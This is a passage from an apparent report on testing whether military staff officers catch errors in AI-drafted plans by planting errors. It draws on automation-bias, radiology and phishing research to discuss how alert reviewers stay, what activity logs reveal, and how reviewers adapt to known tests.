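Mackie reports that operators' detection differed between alerted search, in which they know that a target is likely, and the unalerted search of an ordinary watch. Reece describes a 1963 experiment in which Buckner and McGrath tested people's detection before and after an hour's watch and took the average as their measure of alerted performance. During the last 15 minutes of the watch, people did worse than this on all three tasks. The drop was largest on the task with the lowest alerted performance, though Reece warns that the tasks also differed in whether people used their eyes, their ears or both.

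Evans's laboratory session and clinic can be read as an alerted and an unalerted test of the same cancers. Only an unalerted test would have shown that the radiologists missed some cancers at work that all six found in the laboratory. An alerted test shows whether an officer can find an error, but reveals much less about how many errors the officer finds during ordinary work.

### Short bursts of frequent errors

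Wolfe and colleagues tried to raise people's alertness without making targets common throughout the search. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people practised on 300 X-ray pictures of luggage, half of which contained a target, and then searched 1,000 in which only 2 per cent did. Spread through this search were ten bursts of 40 pictures, half with targets, and people learned after each picture in a burst whether they had been right. With the bursts, they missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. But they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly kept them willing to report a target.

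Bursts did raise d′ in two later studies, one with cytologists (who examine cells under a microscope) screening for cervical cancer and one with newly trained airport screeners. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts raise d′ only on tasks where rarity had lowered it. Wolfe wrote in 2016 that he had not yet had the chance to try bursts in radiology.

The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen pictures, so someone would have to repeat the bursts all day. Forty extra pictures for every hundred ordinary ones is also a lot, since an officer with 2.4 minutes per draft would spend more than an hour and a half on a single burst of 40.

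The National Academies Press chapter reports several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the frequency in the test. Bergum and Lehr found no significant carry-over of this kind with their lamps, so it isn't universal. Still, a headquarters shouldn't measure its officers' ordinary checking the day after a class full of bad plans, because the class may have made them better at catching errors.

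### Announced catch trials compared with a second reader

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe wondered whether it would be better to have one radiologist read each image and use the time saved for catch trials, which are images known to contain a target. Each radiologist would read half as many real images, would know that catch trials were included, and would get feedback on them.

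Chen and Howe tested the idea on students, mostly undergraduates, using simulated images. In one experiment, the students looked for a faint letter T among similar-looking Ls on a noisy background. In the other, they looked for a disc with a fuzzy edge, which represented a malignant tumour, among discs with sharp edges. Targets appeared in 4 per cent of the ordinary images, and the catch trials raised the overall share to 44 per cent. Chen and Howe scored only the ordinary images.

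| | Letters | Discs |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that catch trials gave more hits than double reading | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Odds that they gave more false alarms | 6 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
| Odds that they gave a higher d′ | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Odds that they made people readier to report a target | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

False alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 per cent, with the discs, which were easy to confuse with the background. Chen and Howe concluded that this increase would cost a screening service too much, and advised against a clinical trial. There was weak evidence that d′ had risen with the letters, which were easier to tell apart. The students also took longer to decide that a letter image had no target, 23 seconds on average instead of 14, but took no more time with the disc images.

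The result is less damaging to catch trials than it may look, because Chen and Howe compared them with adding a second reader rather than with a single reader working alone. One reader with catch trials did about as well as two readers without them, at the same workload, and an organisation with only one approver per recommendation would not lose a second reader by using catch trials. The design also changed who checked the flagged images. With catch trials, an image flagged by the first reader counted as a detection if either of two reviewers agreed, and this rule alone may have raised both hits and false alarms. Only seven pairs of students did the initial searching in each experiment.

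Chen and Howe thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic, so they told the students about the catch trials. Evans and colleagues hid planted cases from radiologists who had consented beforehand, but only by keeping those cases to about 1 per cent of the workload, and hiding them would have been impossible at 44 per cent.

### Planting slowly or planting quickly

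Planting few errors gives a slow score, and planting many changes the behaviour that the score is meant to describe.

The formula for the best threshold can be used to estimate how large the distortion could be. Suppose again that the officer has a d′ of 2.2, wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and adjusts fully to the share of drafts that are flawed. If the AI makes 4 errors in 200 drafts a day, the officer catches 25 per cent of them when no errors are planted.

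| Errors planted | Share of drafts flawed | Errors the officer catches | Working days to plant 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 2.1% | 26% | 250 |
| 1 a day | 2.5% | 29% | 50 |
| 4 a day | 3.9% | 36% | 13 |
| 10 a day | 6.7% | 46% | 5 |
| 50 a day | 22% | 70% | 1 |

The test that takes a week nearly doubles the officer's catch rate, and the one that takes a day nearly triples it. Real officers probably adjust less than this. They can't react to errors they miss and never hear about, and many already consider a bad plan worse than a delay, which makes them less sensitive to rarity. The evidence also comes from people searching pictures and displays, not from people checking whether a plan follows an order. But heavy planting is still likely to raise the catch rate, so a commander who sees a score of 70 per cent after a day of it has little idea how many errors got through the day before.

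Correcting for the distortion with signal detection theory may overestimate how many errors an officer catches in ordinary work. Heavy planting could give a quick estimate of d′, and the officer's false alarm rate in ordinary work is easy to measure. The ordinary hit rate would then follow from z(hit rate) = d′ + z(false alarm rate). Evans's figures allow a rough test. With the laboratory d′ of 1.8 and the clinic's false alarm rate of 20 per cent, the formula predicts that radiologists would miss 17 per cent of the cancers at work, but they missed 30 per cent. Some of the difference may be luck, but a hospital that relied on this method would have thought its radiologists much better than they were.

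Spreading the planted errors over many people works better. If 300 officers each receive one planted error a week, the share of flawed drafts hardly changes, and the tester still collects 300 answers in five days. Those answers are enough to estimate the headquarters' catch rate to within about five points, provided every officer gets a different error. The headquarters could also choose some officers at random to receive ten planted errors a day and compare the two groups, which would show how much its own officers' catch rate changes when errors become common. Scoring any one officer would still take most of a year, though, and by then the officer may have moved to another post.

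## Not checking versus checking and missing the error

Suppose an officer approves the fuel plan, which takes its bridge limit from Monday's engineering report even though Tuesday's report lowered the limit to 15 tonnes. The officer may never have opened the engineers' folder. They may have opened Tuesday's report and skimmed past the number. Or they may have read the number, seen that it conflicted with the draft, and trusted the AI anyway.

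The tester scores a miss in all three cases, but each calls for a different remedy. An officer who never opens the folder may need a shorter queue or a reason to look. Telling officers to check more won't help if they already open every report but don't take in what they see. Researchers who run experiments with faulty automation have gradually learned to tell these cases apart, mostly by recording what people look at before they accept wrong advice.

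### What people miss when software watches for them

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had software that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the software could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

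Out of 100 events, the software failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the software missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Students with the software also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

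The results of the group without software show that the unannounced events were easy to catch, which a reliance drill has to assume. The misses therefore count as over-reliance in Hunter's sense, since the students would have done better alone on these events. But Skitka's averages imply that students with the software gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events it handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. An organisation that looked only at total performance would therefore see an improvement.

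On average, the students underestimated the software, judging about 82 per cent of its instructions to be right when 94 per cent were. A survey asking officers how reliable they think the AI is could therefore fail to identify officers who follow its mistakes. But students who felt more strongly that the software let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of the wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66.

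The gauges and the map stayed on the screen throughout, so checking took no more than a glance. But the experimenters did not record where the students were looking. A student who missed a gauge in the red may not have looked at it, or may have looked without noticing where the pointer was.

### When people have other things to do

Taking away people's other work is one way to test whether they miss failures because their attention is elsewhere. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, did this in two experiments with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for faults, and they had to catch any fault the software missed. The software detected a constant share of the faults for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high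 every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software were catching far fewer of its failures than people with the varying software. But when participants only had to watch for faults, they caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the software was constant or varying. The failures were therefore easy to see, and people missed them because they were busy steering and managing fuel.

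Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe what appears to be the first of these experiments. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. The software caught 14 of them at its better setting and 9 at its worse one, which left people 2 or 7 to catch. When the software alternated between settings, people were soon catching over 80 per cent of the faults it missed. When it stayed at one setting, they caught far fewer, whichever setting it was. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the constant version improved but didn't catch up with the others.

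The two constant settings gave surprisingly similar results. People who had seven failures to catch in each block should have done better than people who had two, because frequent errors are easier to find than rare ones. Other research has also found more complacency with more reliable systems. The experiment had only 24 participants split among four versions of the software, so it may have been too small to show the difference.

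An officer whose AI makes mistakes at about the same rate month after month is in the position of the people whose software had a constant error rate, and probably has other work to do as well. A tester should record what else the officer was doing when the planted error arrived. If the same officers catch outdated bridge limits on quiet mornings and miss them when the headquarters is busy, they know how to check but lack the time or attention to do it.

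### Recording what people open

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulation that recorded how people checked an automated aid's diagnoses. Participants ran the life-support system of a remote space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve or a sensor, the aid named the fault, and the participant could accept the diagnosis or check it. The readings needed for checking were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each one then appeared for ten seconds. Manzey and colleagues had worked out beforehand which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, usually two to four, so they could see whether a participant had opened all of them before ordering a repair.

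In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test on it. Fourteen then worked without the aid. The other 42 used one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair the aid carried out, and were explicitly warned to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong.

Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose. The number of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between versions of the aid.

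Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong recommendation, 11 had first opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had skipped at least one. An auditor who looked only at which readings people opened would have classed those 11 as careful.

The time students spent on each reading was more revealing. While the aid was right, those who later caught the wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than the others. When it was wrong, they slowed down, presumably because a number didn't fit. The students who accepted the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that these students had looked at the readings without noticing the conflict. If they had noticed it and decided to trust the aid, they would probably have paused.

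The second experiment tested this with 88 other students. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked which readings the student had opened and how they compared. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the reading on their screen had been much lower.

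Only one of the 11 knew about the conflicting readings and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected it, four couldn't recall everything they had checked, so failing to remember a reading doesn't prove inattention. But four out of five is a much higher share than four out of 77.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that students less often opened the evidence and still missed the error in an earlier version of the simulation. Of 23 students, 74 per cent accepted a false diagnosis, and about a fifth of those had opened everything they needed to check it. Across the three experiments, roughly 19 of the 46 students who accepted wrong advice had opened all the evidence against it. That share is uncertain, as is the rate at which people accept wrong advice, which ranged from 12 to 74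 per cent in much the same simulation. But people clearly miss errors in evidence they have opened often enough that a tester can't assume an opened document has been checked.

### Whether meeting a failure helps

If people don't check because the AI has never let them down, showing them a failure might help. Bahner and colleagues gave all their students the same warning that the aid could fail, but half also experienced two faults during training that set off no alarm. When the aid later missed its first real fault, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms. By the second missed fault, the groups did about equally well, since both had now experienced a failure.

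The training did not help with wrong diagnoses, which the two groups accepted about equally often. In an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, training that included false diagnoses made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a system can fail and keep trusting the others. A headquarters that trains its officers on wrong figures probably shouldn't expect them to look for missing options.

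Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of failures during the work itself. In their second experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it was wrong again, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, 2 of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who were seeing its first failure. With only 11 errors total, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the result needs to be replicated.

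The students who saw an early failure needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their original trust in the aid, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over two hours, they opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, while students who had seen no failure opened 92 per cent. This suggests that people can regain trust in an AI and still check it, at least in the short term. The study can't show whether they would still check after months of correct advice.

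*Bias in the Loop*, the experiment with 2,784 participants in which extra effort discouraged corrections, found no such benefit. Participants checked values that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Some saw only correct values for the first three tables, while others saw errors in the values for all three. Neither this difference nor the offer of a bonus for accuracy meaningfully affected how well they checked later.

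The two results may differ because of feedback. In the space capsule, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so nobody could miss that the aid had failed. A wrong number in an emissions table looks like any other number, and participants who accepted the early errors may never have found out. If so, a planted error that an officer misses and never hears about would do little to make the officer check more.

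Verbal instruction has had mixed results. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. Students with the usual training followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions on average. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, and those taught about the typical errors people make with automation followed 2.59. Only the last group did significantly better than the others. The word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and neither did a second crew member. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that the students missed.

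*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in novices or experts. Skitka's numbers fit the view that training doesn't eliminate the bias, since students with the best training still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, but the review is too pessimistic if it means that training achieves nothing.

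### The same wrong score with a different label

An approver may miss a planted error because they defer to AI, or because they would defer to anyone who had already done the work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated these explanations by changing only the stated source of a score. They gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. They told some teachers that a person had set the score and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from an objective rating. More than 1,300 Greek teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

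When the score was too harsh, the teachers' final marks were 22 per cent further from the right mark if they thought the score came from an AI rather than a colleague. For example, if teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 5 points from the right mark, those who thought it came from an AI would have ended up about 6 points away. When the score was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

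Teachers rated the AI's ability and responsibility more highly when it was harsh, and these ratings accounted statistically for more than half of the effect. This suggests that the teachers saw the student's work well enough but gave more weight to a harsh AI. It isn't proof, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the teachers' opinions of the AI. Teachers who thought a harsh AI was competent might also have read the work less closely, and a record of how long they spent on it would have helped to show whether they did.

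If deference explains most of the effect, teachers differ from the students in the space capsule, only one of whom noticed the conflict and accepted the diagnosis anyway. The difference may come from the tasks. A tank reading either fits a diagnosis or conflicts with it, so anyone who notices a conflict will probably object. An essay mark is a matter of judgment, so a teacher can think it looks low and still raise it only part of the way. For an officer, checking a bridge limit is like checking a tank reading, and deciding whether a plan takes too many risks is like marking an essay.

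A tester can give half the officers a flawed plan labeled as the AI's work and the other half the same plan labeled as a colleague's. The difference between the two groups' catch rates measures the effect of the AI label. If both groups miss the error equally often, the headquarters has a problem with checking in general, and warnings about AI won't solve it. The tester should also plant errors that make plans too cautious as well as errors that make them too risky. Officers may question an AI plan that sends a convoy down a dangerous road but approve one that needlessly cancels the convoy, because the cautious choice looks competent.

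Catch rates depend on who is checking as well as what they check. Monash Business School reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. In *Bias in the Loop*, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors and scored higher overall. An organisation that tries out planted errors on volunteers from its AI pilot project may therefore get lower catch rates than it would from everyone else.

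### Computer marks on medical images

Radiologists worked with fallible software long before language models. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a mammogram that might contain a cancer. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an estimate that CAD costs over $400 million a year and studies that found it did little to increase the number of cancers detected. One reason may be that developers usually test CAD on image sets with many cancers, while radiologists in clinics rarely see one.

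Laboratory studies suggest another reason. People are more likely to find a cancer when the software marks it, but they miss far more cancers when it marks the wrong place or nothing. Radiologists have the same difficulty with newer systems. Dratsch and colleagues showed in 2023 that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms at every level of experience, although the least experienced seemed most likely to follow them.

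Accuracy alone can't show whether image readers stopped looking or looked and agreed with the software, so some researchers track their eyes. Kunar describes a study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people first searched an image unaided, knowing that the software's marks would follow. They covered less of the image in that first search than people who had no software, and seemed to rely on the marks to catch what they missed. An officer who must write down their own options before seeing the AI's could likewise list only one obvious road, knowing that the full list comes next.

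In a study by Rich and colleagues that Kunar cites, people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare and more often failed to look at the target at all. At least some misses therefore come from stopping the search too soon, and asking people to object more readily wouldn't prevent those.

Kunar's own experiments compared ways of showing the marks to students with no training in radiology. In each condition, each student searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which showed a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20, and marked nothing for the other 20. It also put a false mark on a quarter of the normal images. In one condition, students could ask for the marks after searching, but they did so on only 34 per cent of the images. In a second experiment, the marks always appeared after the students had searched on their own. The students missed fewer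 cancers overall than when the marks appeared from the start, and raised no more false alarms.

The 34 per cent shows that a tester should also record whether the approver saw the advice. If officers can approve a plan without opening the AI's reasoning, those who skip the reasoning won't see an error planted there. Some of them would still reject the plan for other reasons and get credit for it.

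### What to log with each planted error

The simplest useful record lists which documents the officer opened, in what order and for how long, along with their searches and any questions they sent through the system. The tester should decide beforehand which documents expose the flaw, as Manzey and colleagues did with their readings. For a sample of the planted errors, someone can also ask the officer right after the decision what a particular document showed.

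With the stale bridge limit, the records might look like this.

| What the record shows | Probable explanation | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The officer never opened the engineers' folder | Did not check | Fewer drafts, or the newest report displayed beside the draft |
| The officer opened Monday's report but not Tuesday's | Checked the wrong document | Practice in looking for newer reports |
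| The officer opened Tuesday's report but can't say what limit it gives | Looked without taking it in | Having the officer type in the limit before approving |
| The officer opened Tuesday's report and knows that the limit is 15 tonnes | Noticed and approved anyway | Asking why, since there may be a good reason |

Each remedy still needs to be tested. Displaying the newest report beside the draft may help less than expected, since students in Skitka's experiment missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events even though the gauges were always in view. Typing in the limit adds work, and in *Bias in the Loop* extra work led people to accept more errors. But that work fell on people who objected, whereas this would fall on people who approve, which ought to lead them to accept fewer errors.

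Detection scores and records of which reports officers opened show more together than either does alone. Suppose two officers each catch 8 of 20 stale figures, a score of 40 per cent. One opened the right report for only 10 of the drafts and caught 8 of those 10 errors, while the other opened it for all 20. The first officer needs to open the report more often, and the second needs to read it more carefully.

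Recording whether each officer opens the report also distinguishes the two officers sooner than the scores do. With 20 drafts, the 95 per cent interval for how often the officer opens the report is 27 to 73 per cent for the first and 83 to 100 per cent for the second. The intervals for how often they catch the error once the report is open are wider and overlap, at 44 to 97 per cent for the first and 19 to 64 per cent for the second.

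Across a whole headquarters, the tester can count how many misses came from officers who didn't check and how many from officers who checked but missed the error. Suppose 300 officers each receive one stale bridge limit. If 120 open Tuesday's report and 72 of them object, the catch rate is 24 per cent. Of the 228 misses, 180 come from officers who never opened the report and 48 from officers who did. If everyone had opened it and done as well as those 120, the catch rate would have been 60 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because officers who open reports unprompted are likely to be more attentive in other ways. To measure the effect of opening the report, the headquarters could choose half of its officers at random and have the system open the newest report for them.

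### What ordinary drafts can reveal

Another advantage of records is that the tester can collect them on every draft, not only on those with planted errors. Scoring one officer with one planted error a week takes most of a year, but the officer opens or ignores sources 200 times a day.

Suppose 100 of those drafts rely on a bridge's limit, and the officer opens the engineers' folder for 30. A stale limit looks the same on the page as a current one, so the officer can't tell which drafts to check and will catch at most about 30 per cent of the stale limits. The tester can establish this ceiling in a day without deceiving anyone or adding errors, but still needs planted errors to find out how far the officer's catch rate falls below it. The ceiling doesn't apply to flaws that make a draft look odd, because those may prompt the officer to open the folder.

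The ordinary record seems to predict who will catch an error better when people differ more in how much they check. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students opened an average of 60 per cent of the relevant readings while the aid was still diagnosing faults correctly. Those who later caught the false diagnosis had opened 89 per cent, and those who later accepted it had opened 49 per cent. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students opened nearly 94 per cent of the readings they needed, which left little room for differences, and those who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had spent as long on each reading as the rest. The record is thus most useful for finding officers who plainly don't check. Once nearly everyone opens the right documents, the only way to tell who is paying attention is to see who catches errors.

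### How the records can mislead

A short time spent on a document can rule out careful reading, because nobody reads a 4,000-word order in 20 seconds, although an officer might search it for the one deadline that matters. A long time is weak evidence of checking, since the officer may have left the report open while away from the desk. The tester should therefore exclude periods without scrolling or typing, and measure time for each document instead of each draft.

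Officers may take longer on a draft because they have noticed an error, so longer times don't show that slow checking catches more errors. In the space capsule, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis took longer over the readings, but they had worked at the same pace as everyone else until then and slowed down because they had noticed something. Ordering everyone to spend four minutes on each draft might produce longer times without helping anyone notice more errors. To find out whether slower checking helps, a tester has to compare officers using their times on sound drafts, before anyone has seen a flaw.

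An expert may check a recommendation without leaving any record. An engineer officer who crossed the bridge on Tuesday knows its limit and can reject the plan in ten seconds without opening anything. Others telephone the engineers or ask the person at the next desk. The tester should therefore never treat a caught error as luck just because the log is empty, and should ask an officer who missed one whether they checked in some other way. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey avoided much of this problem in the second space-capsule experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*. They admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand, and the readings were available only on the screen.

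Questions to the AI are especially ambiguous. An officer who asks it whether the bridge limit is current has shown some doubt, but if the AI took the limit from Monday's report, it may repeat the same figure. The tester should record the question as a sign of attention, not as a check, because the officer hasn't consulted any source other than the AI.

Asking officers what they saw has problems too. The three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow may never have taken in the reading, or may have taken it in and later reconstructed the memory from the aid's diagnosis. The question also tells officers that someone is examining the draft. If testers ask only after planted errors, officers will soon take the question as a sign that they missed something, so testers should also ask after sound drafts. Manzey and colleagues did not have this second problem because they stopped the experiment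 at that point.

Recording more clearly what approvers check can make their checking less thorough. Manzey and colleagues could tell which readings students had looked at because they had hidden every reading behind a click. An office could do the same by replacing the figures in a draft with links, but each click makes checking slower. Students carried out 98 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, but 91 per cent for those that took the most work. On these hardest faults, students whose aid carried out the whole repair skipped the most checks, usually the extra ones needed to tell two similar faults apart.

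Finally, officers who know that the system counts the documents they open can open them all in a few seconds and approve the draft. A record of opened sources is therefore more reliable when nobody has used it to rank people. A tester should be suspicious if officers open more documents after an announcement but catch the same share of planted errors.

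## How reviewers change once they know errors are planted

Officers can adapt to planted errors, just as they can to a count of the documents they open. Some of these changes help the headquarters. An officer who reads every draft more closely because any of them may contain a planted error will also catch more of the AI's own errors. Other changes raise only the score. An officer who has learned to recognise the tester's editing will catch more planted errors but no more real ones. The score rises in both cases, so the commander can't tell from it which change took place.

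### Expecting a test

People check more carefully when they expect a test, and many relax when they think it is over. Suppose an officer catches 60 per cent of errors while expecting a planted one and 20 per cent at other times. The tester plants one error a week on average. The officer knows the schedule but not which draft will contain the error.

| When the planted error arrives | Score on planted errors | Share of the AI's own errors caught |
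|---|---|---|
| Every Monday | 60% | 28% |
| Once a week at a random time, with the result announced at once | 60% | 40% |
| Any time, with a 1 in 1,000 chance for each draft | 60% | 60% |

On the Monday schedule, the officer relaxes from Tuesday to Friday. On the second schedule, the test comes midweek on average, and the officer relaxes for the rest of the week. Only the last schedule never gives the officer a reason to relax, because a test on Monday doesn't change the chance of a test on Tuesday. But the number of results varies from week to week. With 1,000 drafts a week, about 37 per cent of weeks would have no planted error and 26 per cent would have two or more.

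The last row assumes that an officer can stay alert indefinitely. Phishing exercises provide some evidence on this, because they test people who know that tests will come. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, and many companies send their staff imitations to see who falls for them. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, transport, finance and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight imitation emails to each of 14,733 employees picked at random from the whole workforce. The employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises, but each received the emails in a random order at random times.

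The employees clicked on 5.7 per cent of the emails, and 32 per cent of them clicked at least once. They could also report suspicious emails with a button. Only 29 per cent reported anything, but reports came in at a steady rate for all 15 months. So people can keep reporting for a long time when they can't predict the next test.

It's less clear that the exercises made people more watchful for real attacks, since everyone in the experiment received them. Another 6,300 employees had the same button but were not in the experiment, and they reported about 0.6 emails each. People in the experiment reported about 0.2 each, not counting the exercises. This comparison is rough, and the 6,300 may have had jobs with more email, so it doesn't show that exercises make people report less. But it gives no sign that the exercises made people report more of their other mail.

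If the tests never stop, extra watchfulness isn't much of a problem for the measurement, because the officer is now normally watchful. But the score misleads a commander who wants to know how many errors got through before the programme began, or who plans to end it once the scores look good. Lain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people retained what they learned from phishing training for a few days to a few months.

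### Recognising the tester's work

Screeners sometimes spot projected weapons because the images look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute this observation to *Airport security contradictions* by Bassetti (2018), who spent two years doing fieldwork at an Italian airport. In its own interviews and ratings, the team looked for eight kinds of flaw. A weapon can pass through a solid object, lie at an odd angle, have a pale halo, or have the wrong colour, size, distortion, sharpness or edges.

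Screeners found weapons about 6.5 percentage points more often when the flaw was an odd angle, but no more often when the weapon passed through another object. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that an odd angle attracts attention before the screener knows what the object is. To notice that a bomb goes through the heel of a shoe, the screener must first see the bomb.

A tester who edits drafts should worry most about signs of editing that an officer can notice without reading for meaning. If the AI always writes "60,000 litres" and the tester types "60000 litres", the officer will notice the number. A draft that arrives five minutes late because of the editing, or without the link to its source, gives the officer a similar clue. But an officer can find a conflict with the division's order only by reading both documents.

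The tester can check for such clues before scoring anyone by taking 20 sound drafts, editing half of them without introducing an error, and asking a colleague which ones were edited. A colleague who is guessing would get 15 or more right only about one time in 50.

Reviewers can also recognise planted items that are repeated. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied said it replaced at least 10 per cent of its weapon images every year. If it replaced no more than that, about two-thirds of the original images were still in use after four years. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, cabin screeners had practised for several weeks on the same image library later used to score them, and most seem to have scored near the maximum from the start. The hold-baggage screeners practised on different images from those used for scoring, and their scores left room for improvement. Their images were also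 harder, so the comparison can't show how much practising on the same images mattered.

The phishing study may have accidentally taught employees to recognize its imitation emails. The company put a warning at the top of these emails for two-thirds of the employees. Employees without a warning clicked 3,964 times, those with a short warning 1,427 times, and those with a detailed one 1,289 times. But the company didn't add the warning to real emails that its filter found suspicious and let through. Lain and colleagues point out that someone who had fallen for one exercise could have learned that a warning meant another exercise. Part of the benefit might then disappear once the warning also appeared on harmless emails.

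Learning the telltale signs of planted errors harms both the measurement and the work, because an officer looking for odd number formats isn't looking for weak bridges. At airports the damage seems small, because most of the fake weapons projected into X-ray images didn't lie at an odd angle. Staff officers might learn more of these signs than airport screeners do, because a single tester who writes all the planted errors will probably repeat the same tricks.

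### False reassurance

Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who sees weapons only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once a message shows that the software added nothing. But the message only rules out a test. If the screener saw something that looked like a gun, it may be real, so the bag needs more attention.

The opposite message can reassure people too. A screener who has just found a projected gun may look less carefully when inspecting the bag again with the gun's image removed. Graber's *Airport Screeners* reports experiments in which students searched a screen of lines for those that formed a T, some easy to find and some more hidden. The research suggested that a smuggler might get a box cutter past security more easily by also packing an obvious banned object, such as a bottle of water.

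Catching a planted error can make an officer less careful about the AI's own errors. Suppose the AI's draft ignores the Wednesday deadline, and the tester, who hasn't noticed, adds a wrong total. The officer finds the total, learns that it was a test, and gets the original draft back. Having just passed, the officer may approve it with barely a glance. Headquarters could measure this effect by giving officers drafts with a known AI error and adding an easy planted error for half of the officers, chosen at random. If those officers miss the AI's error more often, the tester should send the original draft to someone else for its second review.

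People who fail a test may also find it reassuring. In the phishing study, half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for an exercise. The page identified the email as a test, pointed out the clues they had missed, and offered an optional video and quizzes. These employees gave away passwords or switched on harmful features in attachments 2,730 times, 27 per cent more often than the group that never saw the page.

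Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees, and 151 completed it. Of those who remembered the training page, 43 per cent agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had saved them from a real attack, but this explanation is a guess because only a small group chose to reply. People may also have learned from the exercise that clicking had no bad consequences.

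An officer who misses a planted error could also conclude that someone else stops bad plans, if the message afterward reads "This was a test, and we stopped the plan before it reached the units". The message would be more accurate if it added that nobody would have stopped a plan with a real error.

### "It's only a test"

An officer who notices a wrong bridge limit may assume the tester planted it and take it less seriously, perhaps approving the plan and expecting the tester to intercept it. The officer may well be right that it was planted. If planted errors and the AI's own errors are equally easy to notice, the chance that a noticed error was planted depends only on how many there are of each.

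| Errors planted | Chance that a noticed error is a test, if the AI makes 20 errors a week | If the AI makes 1 error a week |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | 5% | 50% |
| One a day | 20% | 83% |
| Ten a day | 71% | 98% |

In the phishing study, 77 per cent of the emails that participants reported were exercises. In the mammography study, about five of every seven cancers in the workload were planted. Neither group could do much harm by guessing that an item was planted, because an employee who thinks an email is an exercise still has no reason to click on it, and a radiologist found out that a case was planted only by trying to file the report.

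The problem of officers dismissing flaws as tests gets worse as the AI improves. With 20 real errors a week, an officer who does this will soon be wrong. With one real error a week and one planted error a day, the officer will be right five times out of six, and the sixth time a flawed plan may go to the units. A headquarters should therefore plant fewer errors when its AI improves, though each score will then take longer to collect.

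The hospital's approach is a good remedy. The officer should have to reject the draft and say what is wrong before learning whether the error was planted, so that correctly guessing it was planted saves no work. Approving a planted error should also count as a miss, even if the officer later says they knew it was planted.

### Passing the word

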